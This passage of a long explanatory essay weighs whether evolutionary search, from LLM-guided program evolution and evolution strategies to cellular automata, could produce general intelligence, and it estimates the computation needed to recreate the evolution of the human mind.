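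Other comparisons with equal budgets only compare evolutionary systems with each other. The system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) did better than two other open-source systems on six of nine problems, so the details of the search can matter, but the experiment didn't include a simple loop for comparison. Digital Red Queen did include a non-evolutionary alternative, in which the model wrote eight programs and at least one of them beat 22.1% of the human-written ones. But the evolved programs came from 294 searches of 1,000 steps each, so much of their advantage may have come from the larger number of attempts.

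### Evolving a model's weights

In the systems described above, the language model edits text or code and its own weights stay the same. Evolution strategies, which go back to Rechenberg's work in the 1960s, can change the weights themselves. They do so with random noise, so no language model has to suggest the changes. The basic method makes many slightly different copies of a network, scores each copy, and moves the weights towards the changes that did well:

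direction = sum of (score × noise) / (number of copies × σ)

Each copy's weights are the current weights plus σ times its noise, so σ sets the size of the changes. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its score is −(w − 3)², which is highest when w = 3. If w is 0 and σ is 1, noise of +1 gives a score of −4 and noise of −1 gives a score of −16. The direction is (−4 × 1 + −16 × −1) / 2 = 6, so w should increase. Calculus gives the same slope, but this method needed only the two scores. It can therefore train systems for which gradient descent is awkward or impossible. It uses the scores of all the copies to make one change, whereas a genetic algorithm selects a few copies as parents.

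The difficulty with large models is the amount of noise they need. A single layer may have a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, so each copy needs almost 17 million random numbers for that layer alone. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) reduced this number with a method called EGGROLL. In its simplest form, it multiplies one random column of 4,096 numbers by one random row of 4,096 to fill the whole table, so each copy needs only 8,192 random numbers for that layer. The noise in each copy has a simple pattern, but the patterns differ, so the sum over thousands of copies can change the weights in any direction. The computer can also regenerate the noise as needed instead of storing it, which helps the method work on models with billions of weights, according to *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026).

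Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, found that this shortcut loses very little accuracy. In a simplified model of training, when the table is 4,096 wide, the simple patterns make the estimated direction only 0.098% more variable than full noise does. EGGROLL tests each pattern twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi proposed a version that tests each pattern once and compares the score with those of the other copies. They tried both versions on 14 tasks, with models of up to 14 billion weights and the same running time for each version. The new version did better on 11 tasks and not significantly worse on any. The models had already learned from human text before the evolution strategy began.

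### How much comes from the trained model?

The choice of language model often matters more than the choice of search method. When Tsoukalas and colleagues put smaller models into the simplest version of AlphaProof Nexus, it solved none of the nine problems. AlphaProof by itself also solved none. AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a small model. One exception is Digital Red Queen, where Kumar and colleagues saw no significant benefit from larger models in early trials.

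Search still finds better solutions than the model produces in one attempt. A model's first Core War programs were poor, but repeated testing and editing made them much better. The method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices in 48 steps was new, so the model could not have copied it from its training data. Automatic scoring is essential because it lets the system discard the model's many mistakes and build on its few good ideas.

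None of these experiments measures how much the language model contributed to the result. Without its training on human work, the model would suggest little more than random text, and the search would again depend on changes that almost always break the program. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine therefore show what variation and selection can do when they start with a great deal of human knowledge, but they are not evidence that the same process could produce that knowledge from nothing.

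## Does complex behaviour lead towards intelligence?

Before language models, people disputed whether simple rules could approach intelligence just by running long enough, without a store of human knowledge. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram concluded that many simple automata are already as sophisticated as a human brain, if we judge both as computers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reviewed the book that year and argued that a complicated pattern is not a step towards a mind, however long it continues.

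### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil accepted that simple rules can produce behaviour that nobody can predict. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Class 4 automata, such as Rule 110, produce patterns that never quite repeat.
2. These patterns stay at the same level. Trillions more steps produce more of the same kinds of structure and nothing of a higher order.
3. Universality does not help. A universal automaton can run any program, but somebody has to supply the program.
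4. Genetic algorithms do better because selection keeps what works, but they also level off.
5. Running either kind of system for longer will therefore not produce general intelligence.
6. To go further, evolution would have to act on several levels at once, including its own rules.

Kurzweil used "order" to mean information that fits a purpose, so a random string has no order. He said class 4 automata "do not evolve into, say, insects or humans, or Chopin preludes".

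### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram's view rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which treats everything that happens in nature or in a machine as a computation. It asserts that almost all "processes that are not obviously simple can be viewed as computations of equivalent sophistication". This means both that no process can compute anything a universal computer cannot, and that almost every process reaches this limit unless its behaviour is obviously simple. If so, Rule 30, a turbulent river and a brain can all compute as much as a universal computer. Wolfram himself concludes that humans are no more sophisticated in computation or intelligence than many simple programs.

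The main evidence for the Principle is that many simple systems, including Rule 110, have turned out to be universal. But Wolfram concedes that even proving this for a wide range of systems would not establish the full Principle. Universality means that a system can do sophisticated things from some starting configuration, while the Principle is about the particular behaviour we see. Wolfram also describes the Principle as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition. To the extent that it is a definition, we cannot learn anything new about brains from it.

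Most of the confusion comes from the word "equivalent". Two universal systems are equivalent in the sense that each can imitate the other if someone sets it up correctly. In this sense, a laptop showing a clock is equivalent to the same laptop playing chess. With unlimited memory, a worm's nervous system and a human brain might both be universal, even though only the human brain can do algebra.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes a similar objection in *A Rare Blend of Monster Raving Egomania and Utter Batshit Insanity*, a hostile review. Lawyers for Wolfram's company had once threatened to sue him. Shalizi agrees that studying one universal computer teaches us things true of all of them, but denies that this makes Rule 110 as complex as anything in the universe. He also complains that Wolfram never gives a numerical measure of complexity. According to Shalizi, Wolfram counts a pattern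 as complex if it looks interesting and passes standard tests for randomness. Kurzweil's "order" differs from this, since a pattern can meet both criteria without being useful for anything.

Another critic, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, argues in his thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, that Wolfram's deterministic explanation of quantum entanglement breaks Wolfram's own requirements about relativity. This weakens the case that a simple program underlies the universe, but it has little bearing on whether a simple program could become intelligent.

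In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, an interviewer from the newspaper Clarín put Kurzweil's objection to Wolfram in 2005. Wolfram answered that class 4 automata can make surprisingly good music, and that whenever he thinks "they can't do X", he turns out to be wrong because he just hasn't imagined how they do it. He expected that within a few decades technology with very simple rules would do remarkably sophisticated things, and that the Principle would come to seem almost obvious.

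Some evidence supports his distrust of intuition. Conway wrongly guessed that no finite pattern in the Game of Life could grow without limit. Shalizi recalls that Wolfram's own 1985 book on automata said universal computation was impossible in the simplest ones, but Cook proved otherwise. However, Gosper had to find the glider gun that refuted Conway, and Cook had to design an elaborate starting row. Even the music depends on a person to decide how coloured cells become notes. These cases show that simple rules can do more than people expect when someone sets them up well, but Kurzweil's complaint was about what they do without that help.

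### How much information does a longer run add?

One way to test Kurzweil's claim is to measure how much information an automaton's pattern contains. The usual measure, algorithmic complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints an object and then stops. A short program can print a million zeros, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost always takes a program about as long as the list of results, because the list has no pattern that would shorten it.

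For any row of a cellular automaton, one program always works: apply this rule to this starting row t times, then print the result. The shortest program may be shorter still, so

shortest description of row t ≤ rule + starting row + about log₂ t + a constant

Everything here is in bits. The constant covers the instructions for simulating an automaton, and log₂ t is roughly the number of binary digits in t. Only this term grows as the automaton runs, a fact that the theorem by Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also uses. Here are the figures for Rule 30 from a single black cell:

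| Steps | Cells in the row | Bits needed to write the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 10 |
| 1 million | 2,000,001 | 20 |
| 1 billion | 2,000,000,001 | 30 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000,000,000,001 | 40 |

Between the millionth step and the trillionth, the row becomes a million times as long, but its description needs only about 20 more bits, which record only the step number, t. Both ends of the pattern are always black, so anyone who has the row can measure the pattern's width and work out t. The row therefore contains as much information as t, apart from a constant.

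The same limit applies to a genetic algorithm or to Tierra if a formula generates their "random" numbers, as it does in most software. The description then also has to include the number that starts the formula. A program that receives truly random numbers from outside can exceed the limit, because each coin toss may add a bit. But these extra bits serve no purpose, so they aren't a sign of progress.

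### Why the limit does not settle the question

The limit applies to the whole row, and a whole can have a shorter description than its parts. It takes only a few words to ask for a list of every number from 000000 to 999999, but picking out one number from the list usually takes six digits. In the same way, a short program can run every other program:

1. Put all possible programs in order, with the shortest first.
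2. In round 1, run program 1 for one step.
3. In round 2, run programs 1 and 2 for one step each.
4. Continue in this way, adding one more program in every round.

After n rounds this program has carried out n(n + 1)/2 steps. Every program on the list eventually starts, and then runs one step per round for ever. If any program can behave intelligently, this one will eventually run it, even though the shortest description of its memory grows no faster than that of Rule 30. So the limit on information does not rule out a simple system eventually containing a mind.

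However, the wait would be extremely long. There are 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits, the size of a 125-character text message, and most of them would not take their first step for more than 10^300 rounds.

Algorithmic complexity also ignores how much work it takes to get from the description to the object. In the 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring this work and called it logical depth. An object's depth is the time its shortest program takes to produce it. To keep the measure from depending on a trivial saving, Bennett also allowed programs a few bits longer than the shortest and took the fastest of them. Four objects of about the same size show how depth differs from information:

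| Object | Shortest description | Work needed to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Two million white cells | Very short | Little |
| Two million coin tosses | About two million bits | Little |
| Row 1,000,000 of Rule 90 | Very short | About two million short calculations |
| Row 1,000,000 of Rule 30 | Very short | About a trillion cell updates, if there is no short cut |

The coin tosses are shallow because their shortest program only copies them out. Rule 90 is shallow because a formula gives the colour of each cell. If Rule 30 is computationally irreducible, its rows keep getting deeper although they contain hardly any more information. Discussing Wolfram's book in *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin similarly attributes the world's apparent complexity to the long path of deduction from its basic laws to our experience.

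The idea of depth therefore allows for something valuable to develop from a simple start. Living things could be deep, since they are the result of billions of years of trial and error. But depth does not measure intelligence either, because the millionth row of Rule 30 may be very deep and still have no use.

### What an automaton can compute and what it does unprompted

Wolfram strongly suspects that essentially any possible computation exists somewhere in the pattern of Rule 30, although finding a particular one may be quite impractical. For example, a block of 1,000 cells can have 2^1000 different colourings. The first t rows contain t² cells, so there are at most t² places where such a block could begin, and the colourings cannot all appear until t is at least 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150. A machine that had calculated a billion billion rows per second since the Big Bang would have completed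 only about 4 × 10^35 rows.

Even if the right block were found, the cells around it would probably ruin the calculation, because in Rule 30 they can affect every cell in the block within 500 steps. Cook avoided this problem in Rule 110 by choosing the whole infinite starting row.

Most of the work is therefore in choosing the starting configuration. Kurzweil made this point when he wrote that universality does not help without software. A blank computer can run a chess program, but someone has to write the program first. If Wolfram's Principle is true, the right starting configuration exists for almost any complex-looking automaton, but the Principle gives no method for finding it.

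Kurzweil's claim that an automaton never rises to a higher level is harder to defend as a general law. Every finite pattern appears somewhere in an infinite random starting configuration, including von Neumann's self-reproducing machine of about 200,000 cells. If each of those cells had to be in one particular state out of 29, the chance of finding the machine at any given place would be about one in 10^292,000. No theorem rules this out, but nobody will see it happen, so the claim is still a good description of every run that anyone could carry out.

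### Wolfram's experiments on evolving rules

In 2002 Wolfram argued that natural selection explains little of the complexity of living things, because simple programs produce complexity so easily that evolution was bound to come across it. Shalizi objected that this did not account for adaptation, since a model that produces spots does not explain why leopards have them and polar bears do not.

Wolfram later added selection to his automata. In *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* (Wolfram, 2024), he used rules with three colours and a three-cell neighbourhood. Such a rule has 27 entries, one of which stays fixed so that an empty row remains empty. Each of the other 26 can change to two other colours, which gives 52 possible mutations. The first rule erases everything at once, and the search then repeats three steps:

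1. Change one entry at random.
2. Run the new rule from a single coloured cell, and count how long the pattern lasts before it dies out.
3. Keep the change if the pattern lasts at least as long as before. Reject it if the pattern dies sooner or never dies.

A short example can be worked out by hand. Call the colours 0, 1 and 2, where 0 is empty, and start with a single 1. Each row of this table adds one mutation to those above it:

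| Mutation | Rows of the pattern | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 010 now gives 2 | 1, then 2 | 2 |
| 001 now gives 2 | 1, then 22 | 2 |
| 220 now gives 2 | 1, then 22, then 2 | 3 |

Changing the entry for 001 does not make the pattern last longer. But without this change, 220 would never occur, so changing its entry would have no effect. Wolfram found that such neutral mutations are essential, because they accumulate until one more change makes a difference. One of his evolved rules used only 18 of its 26 entries. The other eight could each have any of three values, so 3^8 = 6,561 rules grow the same pattern.

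Runs produced patterns with lifetimes such as 107, 162 and 723 steps. The runs often made no progress for a long time and then improved suddenly after a single mutation. In 100 runs, the search seemed to keep finding improvements eventually. Different runs made patterns last in different ways, and many of the patterns look designed. Wolfram got much the same results when he bred whole populations of rules with crossover.

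More exact goals were harder to reach. When Wolfram selected for a lifetime of exactly 50 steps, most runs got stuck at lifetimes close to 50, although an exhaustive search showed that suitable rules exist. With four colours, which increased the number of possible rules from a few trillion to about 10^38, most runs succeeded.

Wolfram suspects the reason is that a rule has many possible mutations and irreducibility makes their effects practically random, so at least one is likely to be an improvement. This explanation is incomplete. In a simpler test, he gave the points on a grid random scores and moved only to neighbours with equal or better scores, but the search soon got stuck. Extra dimensions helped by providing more neighbours, but he concluded that the scores must also have some regularity for the search to follow.

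Wolfram also thinks adaptation works because the goals are simple. Evolution selects for results, such as living long enough or growing tall enough, and not for how an organism works inside. The experiments support this idea for lifetime, width and a few other features of shape. He acknowledges that nobody can yet say in general which goals an adaptive search can reach.

The experiments also show that judging a pattern by its appearance is risky. One pattern ran for 7,129 steps before settling into a six-step cycle. Another looked partly random for thousands of steps and then died out after 10,863. Kurzweil's premise that class 4 patterns never repeat is therefore an assumption in most cases.

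Wolfram has since built a larger theory on this model. *What's Special about Life?*, an essay from November 2025, looks for features shared by rules selected for a purpose. In October 2026, in *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful*, he gave the name "ruliobiology" to the study of what happens when simple rules undergo adaptive evolution. It aims to capture the essence of biology without modelling any particular organism. Wolfram argues that selection and irreducibility together make an endless variety of forms inevitable in some sense. Houghton (2025) also used the model in *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution*, scoring groups of automata instead of single ones to test how cooperation can drive the evolution of complex traits.

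This work answers part of Shalizi's objection, because selection now does something that random sampling would rarely achieve. But it does not explain why leopards and polar bears look different, since all the patterns grow on the same empty row without any competition. Wolfram states that the model leaves out interactions between organisms and takes self-reproduction for granted.

The experiments also leave out most of what intelligence requires. The patterns receive no information after the first step, so they have nothing to perceive or learn from. The pattern that lasts 10,863 steps does so only from one particular starting cell, and a different start may make it die out at once. An intelligent system has to respond well to unfamiliar situations, which a score for lifetime does not test. The experiments are good evidence that selection can find intricate mechanisms for simple goals, but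 not evidence about general problem solving, because the patterns have no problems to solve.

### Do longer evolutionary runs level off?

Kurzweil was right that genetic algorithms level off, at least when the encoding and the fitness function stay the same. Systems without a fitness function usually level off too. Tim Taylor's *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) observes that most evolving systems in artificial life soon reach a nearly stable state, with no new kinds of innovation.

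However, a limit for a system of one size does not apply to a larger one. Wolfram's searches show how quickly the best possible result can change:

| Kind of rule | Number of rules | Longest lifetime found |
|---|---|---|
| Two colours, five-cell neighbourhood, symmetric | 524,288 | 65 |
| Two colours, five-cell neighbourhood | About 2 billion | 308 |
| Three colours, three-cell neighbourhood, symmetric | About 129 million | 2,194 |
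| Three colours, three-cell neighbourhood | About 2.5 trillion | 10,863 |

The last figure comes from sampling, so longer lifetimes may exist. The longest time a Turing machine can run before halting eventually grows faster with the machine's size than any function a computer could calculate. Wolfram takes this as a sign that evolution need never run out of improvements. That may be true of lifetime, but the table gives no reason to think usefulness grows in the same way.

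A finite limit can also be very high. A language model with 400 million 16-bit weights is a string of 6.4 billion bits. A genetic algorithm that works on strings of this length could in principle arrive at the same model, but the difficulty is finding it among 2^6,400,000,000 possible strings. Kurzweil's argument gives a good reason not to expect general intelligence from running the same small system for longer. It does not show that a larger system with a richer environment must fail, and Channon's results with Geb suggest that size matters.

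### Does evolution have to change its own rules?

Kurzweil's proposal that evolution should also act on its own rules has gained supporters. *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution* (2024) argues that understanding open-ended systems requires explaining how they keep producing new rules as well as new states. The experiments by Adams and colleagues, in which automata switched rules, also give the proposal some support.

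But changeable rules are not enough. In Tierra, the code that programs used to copy themselves could also mutate and evolve, yet evolution still stalled.

It is also unclear which rules would have to change. The laws of chemistry stayed the same while life evolved, but the ways organisms copy, repair and recombine their genes changed. Similarly, a universal automaton never changes its rule, but the programs running on it can rewrite one another, which can produce new methods of copying and selection. Biology is therefore a counterexample if Kurzweil meant that the lowest level must change. He may instead have meant that the methods of variation and selection must be able to improve, but nobody has yet shown that this would be enough, or how many levels of such methods a system would need.

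## Could enough computing power repeat the evolution of the human mind?

Life on Earth is the only known case in which variation and selection produced general intelligence, and several writers have taken it as evidence that people can produce it too. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared the problem to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people built aircraft. Moravec argued that clever animals likewise show that a physical system can be intelligent, so engineers should be able to build one about as quickly as they have developed other technologies.

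Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in premises, roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without a miracle.
2. If evolution could do this, we can probably do it too, before long.
3. So we will probably produce human-level AI before long, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision stops us.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. The second premise is attractive because engineers can plan ahead, while evolution has no foresight. But he also noted that critics could resist it by arguing that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to reproduce.

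Moravec thought that the main obstacle was slow computers. The human eye handles about ten images a second, and he estimated that the brain applies about 1,000 simple operations to each, which makes 10,000 a second. The standard research computer of the time needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly." *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argued that even a billion times more power might not be enough with the ideas then available, and that existing computers might be fast enough if programmed well.

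### Two versions of the argument

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two easily confused arguments. Both assume that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce.

The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution as evidence of how hard it is to design intelligence. If a blind search found a design, such designs can't be too rare or too well hidden, so engineers should find one too, perhaps by a method nothing like evolution. The argument also needs a separate assumption about how good engineers are at solving problems. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if we are optimistic enough about engineers, we no longer need evolution as evidence, because we would expect them to solve even problems that evolution could not.

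The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will soon be fast enough to run a genetic algorithm that does as much searching as natural selection did, and that this will produce comparable results. Nobody would have to understand how intelligence works, but the computers would have to be very powerful.

### Every observer finds that intelligence evolved

The evolution of intelligence on Earth does not show, by itself, that intelligence evolves easily. Whether it appears on most planets with life or on only one such planet in 10^1000, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved, because the other planets have nobody to wonder. This is called an observation selection effect.

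Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to compare two principles. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or 1,000 people if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of these people, and you then learn that your room is among the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all the people God created. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for theories in which more observers exist.

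| | Before you learn your room number | After you learn that it is 10 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling only | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely as tails |
| With self-indication | Tails 100 times as likely as heads | Heads and tails equally likely |

With self-sampling alone, a low room number is strong evidence for heads, because everyone has one if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred does if it landed tails. With self-indication, tails starts with an advantage of 100 to 1 because there are a hundred times as many people if the coin landed tails, and the low room number then cancels this advantage.

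The two principles disagree about whether our own existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If you reason as a random member of the group of intelligent beings, the easy and hard theories of evolution both predict with certainty that you will find intelligence on your planet, so finding it favours neither. Self-indication multiplies the odds in favour of the easy theory by 10^1000, because that theory predicts 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured the hard theory by a trillion trillion (10^24) to one, the easy theory would still be ahead by 10^976 to one.

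Other observations make this result less extreme. Intelligence took billions of years to appear on Earth, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly and almost everywhere, few observers would find themselves in our situation. Under self-indication, intelligence could therefore be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not astronomically rare.

Some philosophers distrust such a strong conclusion from so little observation. Self-indication also implies that we should be certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided that we initially gave the idea any chance above zero. Anyone who rejects self-indication for this reason needs other evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

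### Clever animals and the Earth's timetable

Under the self-sampling assumption, the selection effect hides only how lucky our own ancestors had to be. All observers must have ancestors that passed every necessary step towards intelligence, but they could exist even if other clever animals, such as octopuses, had never evolved on their planet.

Learning, memory and tool use evolved several times from simple beginnings, so they were probably not a rare accident. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses developed large brains separately from us. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl, probes the bowl repeatedly, then pulls out the cork and eats the lobster. Shulman and Bostrom mention Betty, a crow that bent a straight wire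 into a hook, without any training, to lift a bucket of food. The last common ancestor of crows and humans lived about 300 million years ago.

This still leaves room for luck. Shulman's slides, which MIRI, an AI safety research institute, has on its website, give three possible explanations:

- Human-level intelligence also evolves fairly easily from such beginnings.
- The step from a crow, an octopus or a chimpanzee to a human is very hard.
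- The common ancestor happened to have a kind of brain that was unusually easy to extend.

The lack of another human-level species is only weak evidence for the second explanation, because the first such species may prevent others from evolving, and humans have already driven many animals to extinction. Eyes show how the third explanation could be true. They evolved separately in many lines of animals, but all of them use the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same control genes, which a common ancestor already had. Crows and elephants may also have shared some later luck, such as the extinction of most dinosaurs.

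In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of our evolution that intelligence is rare. We know of no reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve should be close to the time a planet stays habitable, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared early in the Earth's history, but we appeared after about four-fifths of its habitable period. The typical time is therefore probably much longer, and we live on one of the few planets where intelligence evolved quickly enough.

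Carter's model can also limit how many lucky steps there were. Call a step hard if it would take longer, on average, than a planet's whole habitable period T. Suppose that n hard steps must happen in order and that each has a constant chance of happening in any year. Among the few planets that complete them all in time, the share that have done so by time t is about

(t / T)ⁿ

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so t/T is about 0.8. The formula then gives:

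| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as the Earth did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | About one in five billion |

A history with hundreds of hard steps is therefore very unlikely. The model also implies that there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

However, we can learn little from the model about how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson explains why with the example of a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks. Suppose one lock takes 100 hours on average and another takes a million years. Burglars almost never open both within the hour, but those who do will have spent about the same time on each, because any longer would have made them fail. In the same way, a step in our past could have been almost impossible without making the fossil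 record look any different.

If the origin of life or of complex cells needed incredible luck, that is no problem for engineers, who already have computers and electricity. Luck in the evolution of brains would be a bigger problem. The evidence from animals suggests that evolution did not need much luck to get from the first nervous systems to the brains of crows, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument has moderate support under the self-sampling assumption and strong support under the self-indication assumption.

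### How much computing did evolution use?

Even if evolution needed only ordinary luck, repeating it may be too expensive. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the cost of simulating all the nervous systems that have existed, without the animals' bodies or surroundings:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, this makes 10^24 neurons.
2. Multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming they had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.
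3. Multiply by the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second.
4. Multiply by 10^9, in order to fit a billion years of evolution into a single year.

The result depends mostly on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The last column gives the total number of operations over the year (about 3 × 10^7 seconds).

| Type of simulation | Operations per neuron per second | Operations per second for the whole simulation | Total operations |
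|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many parts | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. Their upper figure agrees with the table, but the lower one seems to be a mistake, since their own numbers give 10^34. A figure of 10^31 would allow each neuron only one operation every 1,000 seconds.

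The correction supports one of Shulman and Bostrom's conclusions, that a century of progress would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would multiply the supercomputer's speed by about 10^15, bringing it to 10^31 operations per second. Reaching the corrected figure would take about 20 years more.

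Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the economy. Cotra calculated a total instead of a rate. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 were alive at any time and that a typical one was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations per second. This gives

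10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations

The result is close to the lowest total in the table. Shulman and Bostrom counted mainly insects and Cotra counted worms, but both calculations come to about 10^25 operations per second for all the animals alive at one time. The 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives Cotra's total as 10^45, which is 10,000 times the correct figure of 10^41.

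For comparison, the largest training run of known size is that of Grok 4, a 2025 language model, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. The computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold each year, so the largest runs of 2026 may have used around 2.5 × 10^27. Cotra's total is 40 trillion times as large. At that pace, a single run would reach it in about 20 years, but growth is unlikely to stay that fast. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI notes that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

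The gap between the rates is also enormous. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped AI processors with the combined computing power of two million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so two million perform about 2 × 10^21. Even the least demanding simulation in the table would need five trillion times that rate to finish in a year.

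### Could engineers do it more cheaply?

A simulation of evolution would include a lot of computation unrelated to intelligence. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the endless contest between parasites and immune systems. Selection also often worked against intelligence, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. The same fatal mutations also kept occurring. Engineers could avoid much of this waste by selecting directly for intelligence, using a series of tests that gradually become harder.

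Shulman and Bostrom say they cannot tell whether such improvements would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on the answer. Engineers would have to cut 10^41 operations by about 14 orders of magnitude to match the largest runs of 2026. If they simulated the most detailed neurons in the table, they would need a cut of about 24 orders of magnitude.

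The gap could be even wider because the estimates leave out the world in which the animals live. An exact physical simulation of that world would require an impossible amount of computation, and robots in the real world would be far too slow, since they might need millions of years to repeat important stages of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom think that a simple artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature, but nobody has shown which environment would be enough. The gap would also widen if intelligence rarely evolves. If only one living planet in a million produces it, a faithful simulation would need about a million attempts, which adds six orders of magnitude to the computation required.

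The stepped rewards in Avida show how much a good series of tests can help, but people had to choose those rewards. Attempts to evolve ordinary software from scratch have rarely got beyond a few lines of code. AI Programmer, a system by Becker and Gottschlich, needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by random characters. A program that printed "I love all humans" took about six million generations.

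Jeff Clune, one of the creators of POET, proposed a more ambitious way to save effort in 2019. Researchers would build an "AI-generating algorithm" instead of designing an intelligent system piece by piece. The algorithm would have three parts. The first searches for good structures for neural networks, the second searches for good ways for them to learn, and the third keeps inventing tasks for them. The outer search takes the place of evolution, while each network learns during its own lifetime, for example by gradient descent. The search then needs to find only a system that learns well, not every skill the system will have. POET is an early example of the third part, but it can invent only obstacle courses. Nobody has measured how much effort a complete system would save, or shown that it would lead to general intelligence.

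### How the general systems of 2026 were made

The most broadly capable AI systems of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable, were made by training large neural networks in two main stages, not by simulating evolution. First, gradient descent trains the network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text and computer code, most of it written by people. Then reinforcement learning trains it to answer questions, solve mathematical problems and write software, using rewards from automatic checks or from judgements by people and other models.

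Computing power was essential to this, as Moravec expected, but it was not enough by itself. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. AI companies also use a lot of their computing power for experiments that compare training methods. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that better methods recently made the same amount of computation about three times as effective each year. Cotra had assumed an improvement of only about 30% a year, which is the main reason a forecast centred on the 2050s now looks too late. So McCarthy was right that better ideas would matter, although the successful ideas also needed far more computing power than existed in 1976.

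The argument from problem difficulty concluded that engineers would succeed by some method, and the AI systems of 2026 directly support that conclusion. People disagree about whether these systems are fully human-level, but the systems can do skilled work in many fields. Their success does not show that intelligence was easy to evolve, because they learned from the writing of people who were already intelligent. Engineers can succeed even if the argument's premise about evolution is false. If intelligence appears on only one living planet in 10^1000, the people on that planet can still write books and train a machine on them.

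The argument from evolutionary algorithms has gained much less support. Today's systems took trillions of times less computation than the lowest estimate for evolution, but this does not show that an evolutionary search could need as little, because it would have to start without human knowledge. Nobody has tried such a search at close to the necessary scale, and companies have little reason to pay for one while a cheaper method keeps producing better systems.

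## Would an evolved machine mind resemble a human one?

A mind that evolved inside a computer without human writing would have nothing human to imitate, unlike a language model. It might still resemble ours if evolution tends to produce the same kind of mind wherever it starts. Biologists have argued for decades about how far evolution repeats itself, and a recent experiment with simulated eyes is relevant to that debate.

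### Does evolution lead towards intelligence?

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, just as a genetic algorithm favours whatever scores well. Intelligence spreads only where its benefits outweigh the disadvantages of a large brain. Bacteria, for example, have thrived for more than three billion years without brains.

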